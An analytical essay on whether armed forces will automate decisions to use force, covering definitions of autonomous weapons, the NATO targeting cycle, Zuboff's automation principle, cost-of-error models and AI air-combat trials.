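# Will Decisions to Use Military Force Be Automated? The Principle That Whatever Can Be Automated Will Be

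## Automation, autonomy and the decision to use force

The automation principle is the claim that whatever can be automated will be. Applied to war, it implies that armed forces will hand decisions to use force to machines. The argument for this prediction has four premises: machines can make these decisions, automating them gives an advantage, rivals punish a state that abstains, and nothing stops the process.

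Some uses of military force are already automated. According to ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, including ship-mounted guns that use algorithms to target and hit incoming missiles. But shooting down a missile is very different from deciding to start a war, and the principle that whatever can be automated will be could hold for one but not the other. Testing the principle requires knowing exactly which tasks machines have taken over and which ones people still do.

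### Tasks, not machines

Automation is the transfer of a task from a person to a machine. Autonomy is a machine's capacity to carry out a task, once activated, without further human input. Both terms apply to specific tasks, and using them to describe whole machines causes confusion. A cruise missile that flies to coordinates a planner entered is highly autonomous in navigation but has no autonomy in choosing its target.

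In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Sari (2026) lists navigation, flight control, sensor management, communications, self-diagnostics and damage assessment among the functions that modern weapons perform automatically. Not all automated functions raise concern. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, introduced the term "critical functions" for those that do, chiefly selecting and attacking targets.

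### The targeting cycle

Selecting a target is itself a long procedure. The targeting cycle is the series of steps from finding a target through identifying, approving and striking it to assessing the result. Sari works through NATO's version, and his account shows where machines have come in:

1. The commander sets out what the operation should achieve, and NATO's governing council decides which kinds of target planners may consider at all. People do this. Sari's examples of automation begin only at the next step.
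2. Analysts look for things of interest in imagery and other intelligence. Machines are at their most useful here, because the work consists of sifting far more data than people can read. Project Maven, a US military programme, applies computer vision to drone video and satellite images to detect, classify and track objects.
3. Staff establish what the object is, where it is and what it does for the enemy. Software can match its physical or technical signature against those of a known category, such as a type of radar.
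4. Reviewers check the intelligence, then ask whether the target is a lawful military objective and whether the rules of engagement allow an attack. Judging how far to trust a source resists automation. Corroboration resists it less: Israel's Habsora system reportedly checks, for instance, that a suspect's telephone is at a particular address before it alerts an analyst.
5. Commanders rank the validated targets, weigh the expected harm to civilians and approve a final list. Some militaries reportedly use AI tools for the ranking.
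6. The unit with the weapon confirms that the object in front of it really is the approved target, and fires. A weapon can take over both tasks. The Israeli Harpy, a munition that circles over a set area, compares the radar emissions it picks up with a library of hostile signatures and attacks any match without asking for confirmation.
7. Someone establishes whether the strike worked. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships, makes this assessment itself.

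All of this is deliberate targeting, which deals with targets planners know about in advance. When a target appears unexpectedly, staff apply the same tests in compressed form. NATO calls this dynamic targeting.

Sari finds some automation at every stage from discovery to execution, but no system that runs the whole sequence. His evidence is public, so it cannot rule out a secret programme. He also gives a practical reason to doubt that one weapon could run the whole sequence, which is that a munition has too little computing power and too limited a connection to wider intelligence. The most frequently cited counterexample is the Turkish Kargu-2, a small attack drone that a United Nations panel linked to strikes in Libya in 2020. If the panel was right about its capabilities, the drone would have done steps 2 and 6, but Sari points out that the panel's account does not establish that it did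 the vetting in steps 3 and 4.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers often describe a decision as a loop. In US Air Force colonel John Boyd's version, a commander observes, orients, decides and acts, then starts again. A person is *in* the loop if they must approve each attack, *on* the loop if they can only supervise and veto, and *out* of the loop if they have no part once the system is active. If the person does nothing, the weapon does not fire when they are in the loop but does fire when they are on it.

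Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, expected machines to speed up observing, orienting and acting, while the decision phase would still need a human "on the loop". Although they defend human judgment, they call only for a person to supervise operations, not to approve each shot.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) explains that American policy does not require a human to approve each use of force, although many people believe it does. Horowitz's Pentagon office rewrote the policy, which requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise that judgment when deploying a weapon, well before it fires.

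Much of the automation in steps 2 to 5 comes from decision-support systems, software that proposes targets, plans or assessments for a person to accept or reject. Maven and Habsora are examples. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets itself once someone has activated it. A person always makes at least one decision between a decision-support system's output and a strike, although Sari adds that in some cases the person has little left to do but confirm. An army can therefore automate most of the thinking that leads to a strike without owning any autonomous weapons.

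### Three levels of decision

The targeting cycle also presupposes that a war is under way. Decisions about force are made at three levels, and a machine's success at one level is weak evidence that it would succeed at the others.

An engagement decision is whether to fire at a particular target, as when a ship's crew sees a fast object approaching on radar and must shoot or hold fire. An operational decision is about how to run a campaign, such as whether to attack the enemy's radars or its fuel depots in the first nights of an air war. A strategic decision is whether to start, escalate or end a war, as when a government whose ship has been sunk must choose between a protest and a counter-attack. Crews can rehearse engagement decisions many times in a week, but a government may face a strategic decision only once in a generation, with no agreed measure of a good answer.

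A tool that an army bought for one level can end up being used at another. Simonetti and Tripodi warn that when networks show a distant headquarters the battlefield in real time, leaders are tempted to direct individual units, so that the operational level "might disappear or become bypassed".

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The most influential national definition is in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets ...". A weapon counts as autonomous even if a human is watching and could override it, as Gubrud (2015) observed of the earlier version. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) points out that the Pentagon dropped the word "human" before "operator", but the directive's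 glossary still defines an operator as a person, so the change has little effect.

The directive also has a category for semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a given model.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines autonomous weapons in nearly the same way, as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. It explains that, once activated, the weapon strikes when its sensor readings fit a generalised "target profile", such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The user therefore cannot know exactly what the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where.

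*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) treats the two definitions as versions of one predominant view, which is broad enough to include mundane systems that are decades old. Britain used a narrower definition in 2018. Sari recounts that it argued that the Phalanx detects targets using parameters its controller has set, and cannot both detect and select a target by its own reasoning. By that definition, hardly any existing weapon would count as autonomous. Claims that autonomous weapons are already common, or that none exist, may therefore reflect only a choice of definition.

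Three cases show where the definitions strain.

A landmine explodes when a person or vehicle sets it off, without anyone approving that particular victim. The ICRC therefore considers it an autonomous weapon, though a simple one. The Pentagon's directive explicitly excludes mines. Sari would exclude them on principle, because a mine reacts to pressure or proximity and does not choose between possible targets. The disagreement has few practical consequences because separate treaties cover mines, but it shows that the ICRC cares most about whether the user knows who the victim will be, while Sari cares most about whether the weapon chooses its target.

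A homing missile fired at a chosen ship seems easy to classify, because a person picked the ship, even if the missile finds and locks on to it only after launch. The Pentagon classes such missiles as semi-autonomous, provided that crews fire them so that only the chosen target is likely to be in view when the seeker switches on. The ICRC likewise does not count a weapon as autonomous if its autonomy consists in locking on to a pre-defined target. But if the crew fires the same missile, unmodified, into a wide stretch of sea to hit any warship of a certain class, it becomes an autonomous weapon.

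A drone that completes its attack after losing its radio link may or may not be an autonomous weapon, depending on whether the pilot or the software selects the target. If the pilot had already marked a particular truck and the drone only follows it, the drone resembles the homing missile, because the pilot selected the target even though he can no longer call off the attack. If the pilot had only flown the drone into an area, and the software then searches for something that looks like a truck, the drone is an autonomous weapon. It counts as one even when the link holds, because the American directive classifies a weapon by what it *can* do after activation, and treats one with both autonomous and non-autonomous modes as autonomous. Jamming gives the question practical importance. In War on the Rocks, Horowitz cites the disruption of remotely piloted systems in the war in Ukraine as a reason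 why militaries need AI-enabled weapons.

### The dispute of 2026

The definitions fit these cases fairly well once one asks who picked the target. But each case concerns a munition, and in 2026 the debate moved to the software behind it. In a memorandum on 5 June, the president ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

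In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argue that officials still read the definition of autonomous weapons with a drone or missile in mind. They say the lethal choice is moving into the software that fuses sensor data, assigns targets and directs many drones at once. They want the definition to cover "any agent", whether in a munition or in software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, would instead update the existing definitions, and sees the underlying problem as a lack of agreement about what "autonomous weapons" means.

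Bondar and Mande make two proposals, one much broader than the other. The narrower one covers software that picks a target and sends a drone to strike it without anyone's approval. Such software arguably meets the present definition already, because that definition is based on function. The text before the United Nations expert group in Geneva in June 2026 makes this reading easier, since it describes a combination of weapons and "functionally integrated technological components". It would be sensible to make this explicit in the directive, which excludes systems that are not weapon systems and so leaves room for argument about software that the military buys separately. But Bondar and Mande also write that the directive would cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That would include software that only ranks targets for an officer to approve, and would remove the distinction between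 decision support and autonomous weapons.

In a letter to the defence secretary, US senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks of a revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgment over the use of force. A government could make all of these changes without changing the definition.

### One battery, three modes

An imaginary air-defence battery guarding an airfield has a radar, a computer, a launcher and a crew. In this example, the equipment stays the same and only the mode changes.

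| Decision | Manual | Supervised | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to place the battery, which sector to cover, when to switch it on | People | People | People |
| What counts as a threat | Crew, case by case | People, in advance | People, in advance |
| Detecting and tracking objects | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Calling this object hostile | Crew | Machine, subject to veto | Machine |
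| Which object to shoot first | Crew | Machine, subject to veto | Machine |
| Firing | Crew | Machine, unless the crew stops it | Machine |

In manual mode the crew is in the loop, and the battery is a semi-autonomous weapon. In supervised mode the crew is on the loop, and the battery is an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon exempts it from special senior review when the battery defends a manned site against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other objects. In fully automatic mode the crew is out of the loop until the period of activation ends. Few armed forces use weapons this way. The ICRC finds that a human operator who can intervene supervises almost all autonomous weapons in real time.

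Human supervision can weaken even when nobody changes the system's operating mode. Suppose missiles fly at 300 metres per second and the radar detects them at 15 kilometres. The crew has 50 seconds to respond to a single missile, but only five seconds for each if ten arrive together. As the number of missiles grows, the crew eventually has too little time to use its veto in most cases.

From left to right across the table, the crew's judgment about each individual object gives way to a decision someone makes beforehand about anything that fits the profile, in this sector, for as long as the battery is on. The ICRC concludes that commanders must therefore judge the lawfulness of every possible strike before they activate the weapon. Sari replies that they cannot complete that judgment in advance, because the duty to verify a target concerns the actual object, which nobody has yet seen. If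 an airliner with a dead transponder strays into the sector, a manual crew may notice that it is climbing slowly along a civil air route and hold fire. In automatic mode, the passengers' safety depends on whether the people who wrote the profile considered airliners.

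## What the principle claims and how it is applied to war

Writers usually attribute the automation principle to Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist and professor emerita at Harvard Business School, as the first of her three laws. The other two are that everything that can be "informated" will be, and that every digital tool that can be used for surveillance and control will be. Zuboff coined the verb "informate" in the 1980s to mean turning activities and events into data. Both the attribution and the exact wording of the laws are second-hand. They may come from her series of articles in the German newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, which Lucas, in *The Surveillance Business*, says began in 2013.

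The law on surveillance circulates in two versions, one without exceptions and one that applies only in the absence of restrictions and sanctions. If the automation law has the same condition, it predicts only what happens when nobody intervenes, so a treaty or a general staff's refusal to automate could prevent automation without proving the law wrong.

Zuboff's other writing fits the conditional version better. In her essay *Dark Google* (2014), she attributes Google's rise to its move into a "blank area" where old rules no longer applied and nobody had written new ones. For example, Google photographed people's homes for Street View without asking, and only later met protests and restrictions in many countries. Her remedy is what the economic historian Karl Polanyi called a double movement, in which laws and institutions develop to check the market. Zuboff (2019) later wrote in New Labor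 Forum that surveillance capitalism, her term for business built on harvesting data about human behaviour, "is not inevitable". She argues that economic imperatives drive it and that it is easy to imagine digital technology without it.

### The technological imperative

The broader idea that people will do whatever technology makes possible is older. Its best-known theorist, the sociologist Jacques Ellul, argued in *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954 and in English ten years later, that "technique", his word for all efficient methods in every field, develops by its own logic. In his view, once calculation shows which method is most efficient, people can only approve it. He applied the idea to weapons, quoting the French politician Jacques Soustelle's remark about the atomic bomb, "Since it was possible, it was necessary."

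The nuclear bomb is a poor example of the rule, because for some states it was possible but turned out not to be necessary. Sweden worked towards one for years before giving up the project in the 1960s, and several other countries with the industry to build one never have.

In the late 1960s, the systems planner Hasan Ozbekhan made a more modest complaint in his paper *The Triumph of Technology*, subtitled *"Can" Implies "Ought"*. The subtitle reverses a maxim associated with Kant, that "ought" implies "can", which means that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Ozbekhan thought planners had come to treat feasibility as a sufficient reason to act and had stopped asking which ends were worth pursuing. He was criticizing a bad habit of reasoning, which people can correct, although Ellul doubted that they could.

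### Four readings of the principle

"Whatever can be automated will be" can mean at least four things, and different evidence would count against each.

| Reading | Machines will take over... | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | every task they can do, eventually | With a deadline, a feasible task that people still do when the deadline passes. Without one, almost nothing |
| Profit | every task they can do more cheaply, counting all costs | A task that people keep for years although independent figures show that a machine would be cheaper |
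| Competition | every task where automation beats the human method in a contest | An automated method that has clearly beaten the human one, and that the losers still do not adopt |
| Default | every task, unless someone or something prevents it | A task that stays with people although every obstacle on a list drawn up beforehand is absent. Without such a list, nothing |

Underground trains show how much depends on the choice. London's Victoria line opened in 1968 with trains that drove themselves between stations, yet an operator still sits in the cab, works the doors and starts the train. Lille, in northern France, opened a driverless metro in 1983, so machines have been able to do the London operator's remaining tasks for more than 40 years.

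A defender of the feasibility reading can reply that London has not yet got round to removing the train operator, and a defender of the profit reading that converting old tunnels would cost more than the wages it saved. The second reply may be true, but the cost estimate has to come from engineers, because inferring it from the operator's presence would be circular. The competition reading yields no prediction here, since no rival company runs trains through the same tunnels. On the default reading, union opposition, nervous passengers and the cost of conversion could each count as what prevents automation, so the operator's presence is not evidence against that reading.

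The default reading is empty if every task that people still do counts as one that something has prevented machines from taking over, because the claim is then true whatever happens. To give it content, its defenders must name the obstacles in advance and explain why these will be too weak. The open-ended feasibility reading does make a claim about the future, but nobody can check it by any particular date.

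Armed forces do not earn profits, so the competition reading is the natural one for war. On this reading, automation can spread even if nobody wants it, because those who abstain lose and then either copy the winners or disappear. The political scientist Allan Dafoe treats this kind of competition as the mechanism behind the more defensible forms of technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society more than the reverse. But competition should work more slowly between states than between firms. Firms go bankrupt every day, while states rarely fight major wars and even more rarely cease to exist, so a state can keep an inferior method for decades before anything exposes it.

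### From feasible to worthwhile

Forecasts of mass automation often assume that employers will automate whatever work machines can do. A well-known estimate put 47% of US employees in occupations at high risk of becoming automatable within 10 to 20 years. Das Progressive Zentrum, a German think tank, thinks such figures vastly overestimate how many jobs will become redundant, partly because jobs usually combine tasks that machines can do with tasks they cannot.

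Similar alarms have come and gone. The New York Review of Books describes a 1980 *Time* cover that showed a robot strangling workers. US unemployment approached 10% soon afterwards, then fell by half by the end of the decade, and the worry receded until the economic collapse of 2008 revived it. But falling unemployment does not refute the automation principle, because machines can take over many tasks while the people who used to do them find other work.

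Economists have modelled when firms adopt a machine that can do a task, a step the forecasts leave out. In *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998), Joseph Zeira assumed that each invention lets machines take over one more task, but that a firm adopts the machine only if it costs less than the wages it saves. If a worker does the task for a wage *w*, and a machine needs *k* units of capital that rent for *r* each, the firm automates when *rk* < *w*. Firms in high-wage countries therefore adopt some inventions that firms in low-wage countries do not.

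Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo generalised this in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018). They rank all tasks from those where people have the least advantage over machines to those where they have the most. In simplified notation, let *T* be the last task in the ranking that machines can do, and *C* the last that they can do more cheaply than people at current wages. Firms automate up to the smaller of *T* and *C*. If *T* is smaller, every new invention leads directly to more automation, but if *C* is smaller, an invention changes nothing until wages rise or machines get cheaper. The feasibility reading in effect assumes that *C* always catches up with *T*. In their model, the economy can also create new tasks in which people start with an advantage, so people can keep working even as machines take over old tasks.

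Historical evidence shows a wide gap between feasible and actual automation, although one popular piece of evidence proves less than it seems to. James Bessen's *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016) traced about 270 occupations from the 1950 US census and found that only one, elevator operator, had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. But Bessen counted occupations, and the principle concerns tasks. Bookkeepers still exist, for example, though software now does the sums. His count shows that machines rarely take over an entire job, and the targeting cycle fits this pattern.

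In *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), Maja Svanberg and colleagues directly assessed tasks that computer vision could do. They asked people who knew each task how accurate a system would have to be, estimated the cost of building and running one that good, and compared it with the wages the system would save. At the prices of the time, automation would have saved money on tasks accounting for only 23% of the wages that US employers paid for such work. For example, a small bakery employs five bakers, each earning $48,000, who spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. A camera system could save the bakery roughly $14,000 a year in labour, which is less than the system would cost. It could become worthwhile if a supplier spread the cost of building one system over thousands of bakeries.

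In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), Acemoglu multiplied Svanberg's 23% by an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of tasks in the US economy, and concluded that firms would profitably automate or assist about 4.6% of tasks within ten years. The profitable share is probably higher than 23% for office work, because a single language model can serve thousands of different tasks with little adaptation, whereas a vision system in 2024 usually needed costly training for each new job. *The Iceberg Index* (2025) put the work that AI could technically do at 11.7% of US wages, and the computing and technology work where adoption was already visible at 2.2%. Some of that gap is only delay, and both estimates predate the more capable systems of 2026. The exact percentages will date quickly, but military planners, like firms, will still have to judge whether automating a task is worthwhile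 once it is feasible.

### When errors are costly

A rule for automating military decisions has to account for the harm that mistakes can cause. An air-defence crew that misjudges a radar track can kill an airliner full of people, a far greater harm than the dough wasted when a baker misjudges an ingredient.

Let *M* be the cost of having a machine make one decision and *m* its error rate. Let *P* and *p* be the same figures for a person, and *L* the loss that one error causes. The machine is the cheaper choice when

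*M* + *mL* < *P* + *pL*.

Suppose a machine costs 1 per decision and errs 2% of the time, while a person costs 10 and errs 1% of the time. If each error causes a loss of *L*, the machine has the lower expected cost when 1 + 0.02*L* < 10 + 0.01*L*, which is true as long as *L* is below 900.

| Loss per error | Total for the machine | Total for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 11 |
| 900 | 19 | 19 |
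| 5,000 | 101 | 60 |

In general, the threshold is (*P* − *M*) / (*m* − *p*), provided the machine makes more errors than the person. Accuracy matters much more here than price. If the machine were free, the threshold would rise only from 900 to 1,000, but if its error rate fell from 2% to 1.1%, the threshold would rise to 9,000. If the machine became as accurate as the person, there would be no threshold, and the cheaper machine would be the better choice however much was at stake. An argument that relies on machines making more mistakes than people would then no longer hold.

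A person and a machine can also share the decision. Suppose a person checks the machine's output at a cost of 5 and catches three quarters of its errors. The total is then 6 + 0.005*L*. With these numbers, the combination always beats the person working alone, and it beats the machine working alone once an error costs more than about 333. This helps explain why armies buy so many decision-support systems. The benefit depends on the reviewer catching errors, since a reviewer who catches none adds 5 to the cost of every decision and leaves the error rate at 2%.

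The rule is simple, and three of its simplifications matter in war.

The principle counts only the losses that the decision-maker bears. If an army bears a tenth of the harm its errors do, because most of the dead are foreign civilians, it will compare a tenth of *L* with the threshold. It will then automate decisions whose total harm per error is up to 9,000, although a planner who counted all the harm would stop at 900.

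It also treats errors as independent. Two hundred crews make different mistakes on different days, but 200 batteries running the same faulty software can all make the same mistake at once, and an enemy who discovers the fault can trigger it on purpose. The batteries' average error rate might be no worse than the crews', yet the damage could be far greater, because 200 simultaneous failures may lose a war that would survive the same number spread over time.

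It also assumes that the error rates and the loss are known. Engineers can estimate error rates for a gun that shoots down missiles, but nobody has such figures for a strategic decision, where even the size of the loss is open to dispute.

Rivalry adds to the person's total an expected loss per decision, *R*, from being slower or weaker than an enemy who has automated. That total becomes 10 + 0.01*L* + *R*, so the machine is the better choice whenever *L* is below 900 + 100*R*. In the last row of the table, the person was the better choice by 41. If *R* is more than 41, the machine becomes the better choice, although it still makes twice as many errors and each error still causes a loss of 5,000. A government can therefore have good reason to adopt a machine it knows is worse at the task than its own officers.

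### The argument for war

With these pieces in place, the four premises of the argument for war take a more exact form:

1. **Feasibility.** Machines can make decisions to use force well enough for armed forces to rely on them.
2. **Advantage.** A force that hands these decisions to machines fights better than one that leaves them to people.
3. **Competitive pressure.** A state that abstains while its rivals automate loses, or fears losing, so much that it will follow them.
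4. **No sufficient restraint.** No law, agreement, professional habit, public opposition or fear of error is strong enough to outweigh that pressure.

*Conclusion:* states will automate decisions to use military force.

This argument combines the competition reading with the default reading. Because the fourth premise lists the restraints, a case in which one of them held despite real pressure would count against it. Armed forces have left people some tasks that could be automated, and the reasons need to be examined case by case.

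The argument is valid only if all four premises concern the same decisions. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles is evidence of feasibility only for engagement decisions, so combining it with evidence of competitive pressure, such as the rivalry between the United States and China, does not show who will decide to start a war.

The premises also affect one another, because the cost rule makes the meaning of "well enough" in the feasibility premise depend on *R*. A frightened government will rely on a machine that a secure one would reject, so evidence that today's systems make too many mistakes is a weaker objection than it appears, unless the mistakes are bad enough to cancel the military advantage as well.

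A state that holds back from automation alone exposes itself to the pressure in the third premise. That pressure disappears if all the rivals hold back and each can verify that the others are doing so, even though the machines are as capable as before. Much of the disagreement about whether automation is unstoppable is about whether states could ever verify such an agreement, since a weapon's software is much harder to inspect than a missile silo.

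The argument also needs all four premises to be true. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together only about 41%. The prediction could be more likely than that, because it could be true for other reasons. For example, a country short of recruits might automate to save soldiers even if no rival threatened it. Refuting one premise would therefore defeat this argument without showing that the prediction is false.

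The argument is also not a recommendation. An official who concludes that his country should automate because automation is coming anyway is making the mistake that Ozbekhan described. That mistake can help make the prediction true. The third premise requires only that governments fear losing, and a government that believes its rivals are bound to automate has reason to fear losing before any of them does.

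The conclusion is also vague about how many decisions states will automate, and by when. If it means that states will automate *some* decisions to use force, it came true decades ago with ships' anti-missile guns. A single important decision kept by governments would refute the stronger claim that machines will make *all* such decisions, including whether to go to war. The serious dispute is over how far automation will spread from firing at missiles to attacking people, running campaigns and starting wars.

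## Which military decisions machines can make well

Even a random-number generator wired to a gun could decide whether to fire, but no armed force would rely on it. Under the cost rule above, whether to rely on a machine depends on its error rate, so a force must know that rate in the conditions where it will use the machine.

Some error rates are much easier to measure than others. According to an article from the US Army War College, when software identifies an enemy vehicle, people can in principle check the identification and retrain the software if it was wrong. The article describes plans written by language models as a different challenge. Plans are harder to check because there is no correct answer to compare them with.

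### Prediction and judgment

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, use economics to work out where machines can be relied on. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action, which match the steps of Boyd's loop. Suppose a ship's radar picks up a fast object. The data are the radar track. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as by estimating that the object is 90% likely to be a hostile missile. Judgment means deciding what outcomes are worth, such as how bad it would be to shoot down an airliner compared with letting a missile through. The action is to fire or hold fire.

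A different judgment can reverse the decision even if the prediction stays the same. Let *q* be the probability that the object is hostile, *H* the harm of letting a hostile missile through, and *A* the harm of shooting down something innocent. Firing is the better choice when *qH* > (1 − *q*)*A*, or when *q* is above *A*/(*A* + *H*). If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%, and the ship should fire if it estimates *q* at 90%. If the missile could only hit an empty pier, so that shooting down an innocent aircraft would be 20 times worse, the threshold is about 95% and the ship should hold fire at the same estimate. More radar data would improve the estimate of *q* but would not supply *A* or *H*.

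Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument then runs as follows:

1. Machine learning makes prediction better, faster and cheaper. In their sense of the word, recognising images, translating text and winning at Go are all prediction.
2. When a good gets cheaper, demand rises for whatever people use with it, as cheaper bread expands the market for butter. More predictions mean more occasions when someone has to decide what the outcomes are worth.
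3. Sometimes a person can make that judgment in advance, by stating exactly which conditions should lead to which action. A machine can then apply one act of judgment to any number of cases. In medicine, some diagnoses lead directly to a standard treatment.
4. Other situations vary too much for anyone to write the rule beforehand. Treatment for diabetes or depression depends on the patient, so each prediction needs a fresh judgment.
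5. Prediction also depends on relevant data that nobody has corrupted, and in war the enemy will try to corrupt them.

Machines should therefore do best where data are good and goals are agreed. Goldfarb and Lindsay classify military tasks accordingly:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clearly defined judgment** | Machines have the advantage: logistics and administration | Automation is risky: targeting errors |
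| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together: intelligence and planning | People have the advantage: strategy and command |

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2021), Goldfarb and Lindsay expect full automation mostly where data are good and judgments are straightforward. They think military operations usually involve poor data and difficult judgments, and they conclude that greater reliance on AI will make people more important in war.

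The table is more useful for sorting conditions than for sorting tasks. Shooting down missiles over open sea belongs in the top left, because the radar track is clear and the crew agrees about the goal. If the enemy jams the radar, the same task moves to the top right. If the ship sails under a busy air route during a tense peace, the task also moves down a row, because the crew must weigh the ship's safety against the risk of starting a war.

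### What commercial AI has that war lacks

Lindsay took the argument further in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, written after the release of ChatGPT. He argues that commercial AI works because companies operate within stable institutions. Shared technical standards keep data consistent, contracts and courts make other people's behaviour predictable, and a firm's managers can usually agree on what they want. War breaks out where such institutions are weak and each side has reason to lie to the other, so the conditions that favour war are the worst ones for AI.

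To test this, Lindsay takes eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell consider favourable to machine learning:

- well-defined inputs and outputs
- large sets of examples
- clear feedback on clear goals
- no long chains of reasoning that need common sense
- no need to explain the decision in detail
- tolerance for error
- a problem that changes slowly
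- no need for physical dexterity

He finds that only the condition of tolerance for error looks easier to meet in war, and hostage rescues and nuclear operations don't have that tolerance. If AI speeds up war, as its advocates promise, the problem it has learned to solve will also change faster, making the condition about slow change harder to meet.

Lindsay cites the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's planned shield against ballistic missiles. Parnas argued that programmers would have to make assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys that the enemy could change on the day of battle. Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before a real attack. Military software usually becomes reliable because people repair it in the field, and he recalled programmers flying out to Navy ships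 by helicopter. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

This argument is strong against software that must work the first time in a war nobody can rehearse, but much weaker against a ship's anti-missile gun, because a navy can test the gun on target drones year after year and correct what goes wrong. Lindsay accepts that wars contain routines and that militaries already use automated weapons where the problem is stable and well defined. But he thinks the best candidates for automation are the parts of military work most like peacetime office work, such as logistics, personnel, medicine and intelligence analysis.

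Better models have also weakened two of the eight obstacles since he wrote. General-purpose models can now work through long chains of reasoning and draw on wide background knowledge. They can explain a recommendation at any length, although the explanation may not reflect how they reached it. Most of the other obstacles are features of war, so a better model does not remove them. For example, if an enemy hides his reserves, that information is missing from the data no matter who analyses it.

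### Can a machine learn judgment?

Goldfarb and Lindsay treat judgment as the part of a decision that stays human. The best reply is that machines may be able to predict judgment too. A model trained on a commander's past orders, the rules of engagement and legal reviewers' decisions could estimate what the commander would decide in a new case. Developers train language models in a similar way, using people's ratings of earlier answers. Johnson (2022) expects the line between machines that predict and people who judge to become increasingly blurred. In remarks that Georgia Tech published, Lindsay himself has asked when judgment will be automated, or whether parts of it cannot be.

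The reply works for judgments that people make often and mostly agree about. If 50 experienced officers would all refuse to strike a fuel truck parked beside a school, a model can probably learn to refuse too. This is harder where the officers disagree, because someone must then judge which officers the model should imitate. That judgment is made earlier and by fewer people. Much is still automated, since one choice in a ministry could replace thousands in the field.

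Rapid progress in general models helps less with conflicts between aims. In War on the Rocks, a planner at US Forces Japan describes using language models throughout live work on a campaign plan. The models made coherent drafts much easier to produce, but they could not resolve the tension between objectives that could not all be met. A model will rank those objectives if a planner asks, but the ranking has no authority, because governments decide which ally's interests come first. Brenner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, likewise expects AI to improve strategic planning and short-term political forecasts, but not to be reliable for judgment.

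### Air combat

The longest public series of tests of machines in engagement tasks is in air combat. In August 2020, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which software flew simulated F-16 fighters. Eight teams competed, and each had spent less than a year on its program, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0.

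The contest was a more limited test than the score suggests. The aircraft could use only their nose cannon, and Heron's program had perfect information about both planes (Aviation Today, 2020). Nobody had yet trained the program to follow the rules that keep pilots safe (The Washington Times, 2024). DARPA's own programme manager warned that simulation is "doomed to succeed" (quoted in The Next Web, 2020).

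The next step was a real aircraft, the X-62A, an F-16 modified to let software fly it. It made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and in the last month it fought mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Two pilots stayed aboard the X-62A for safety. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reports that officials acknowledged gaps between simulation and flight and would not say who won, citing national security. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base. Engineers could fix problems quickly, but as a result the early flights tested different software from the later ones.

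*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (May 2025) reported that the aircraft still lacked real sensors, contested environments and uncooperative opponents. The Air Force filled the first gap in April 2026, when an AI agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a real T-38 training jet 27 times over eight flights (DefenseScoop, *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts*, 2026). Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) calls the intercepts successful, but the company supplied the sensor and has an interest in reporting success. Intercepting a training jet is also much easier than beating an enemy fighter that jams, releases decoys and shoots back.

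By July 2026, AI was also flying an F-16, one of a group of ordinary fighters converted for testing, with a pilot aboard who could take control by flipping a switch. In its announcement, DARPA (2026) said that many hard questions remained about how well combat AI would perform in the confusion of modern war and whether it could be trusted. The hardest problems arise beyond visual range, where most of the fight takes place. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) still describes this as a challenging problem for machine learning, because each side sees only part of the situation and must plan far ahead with few missiles.

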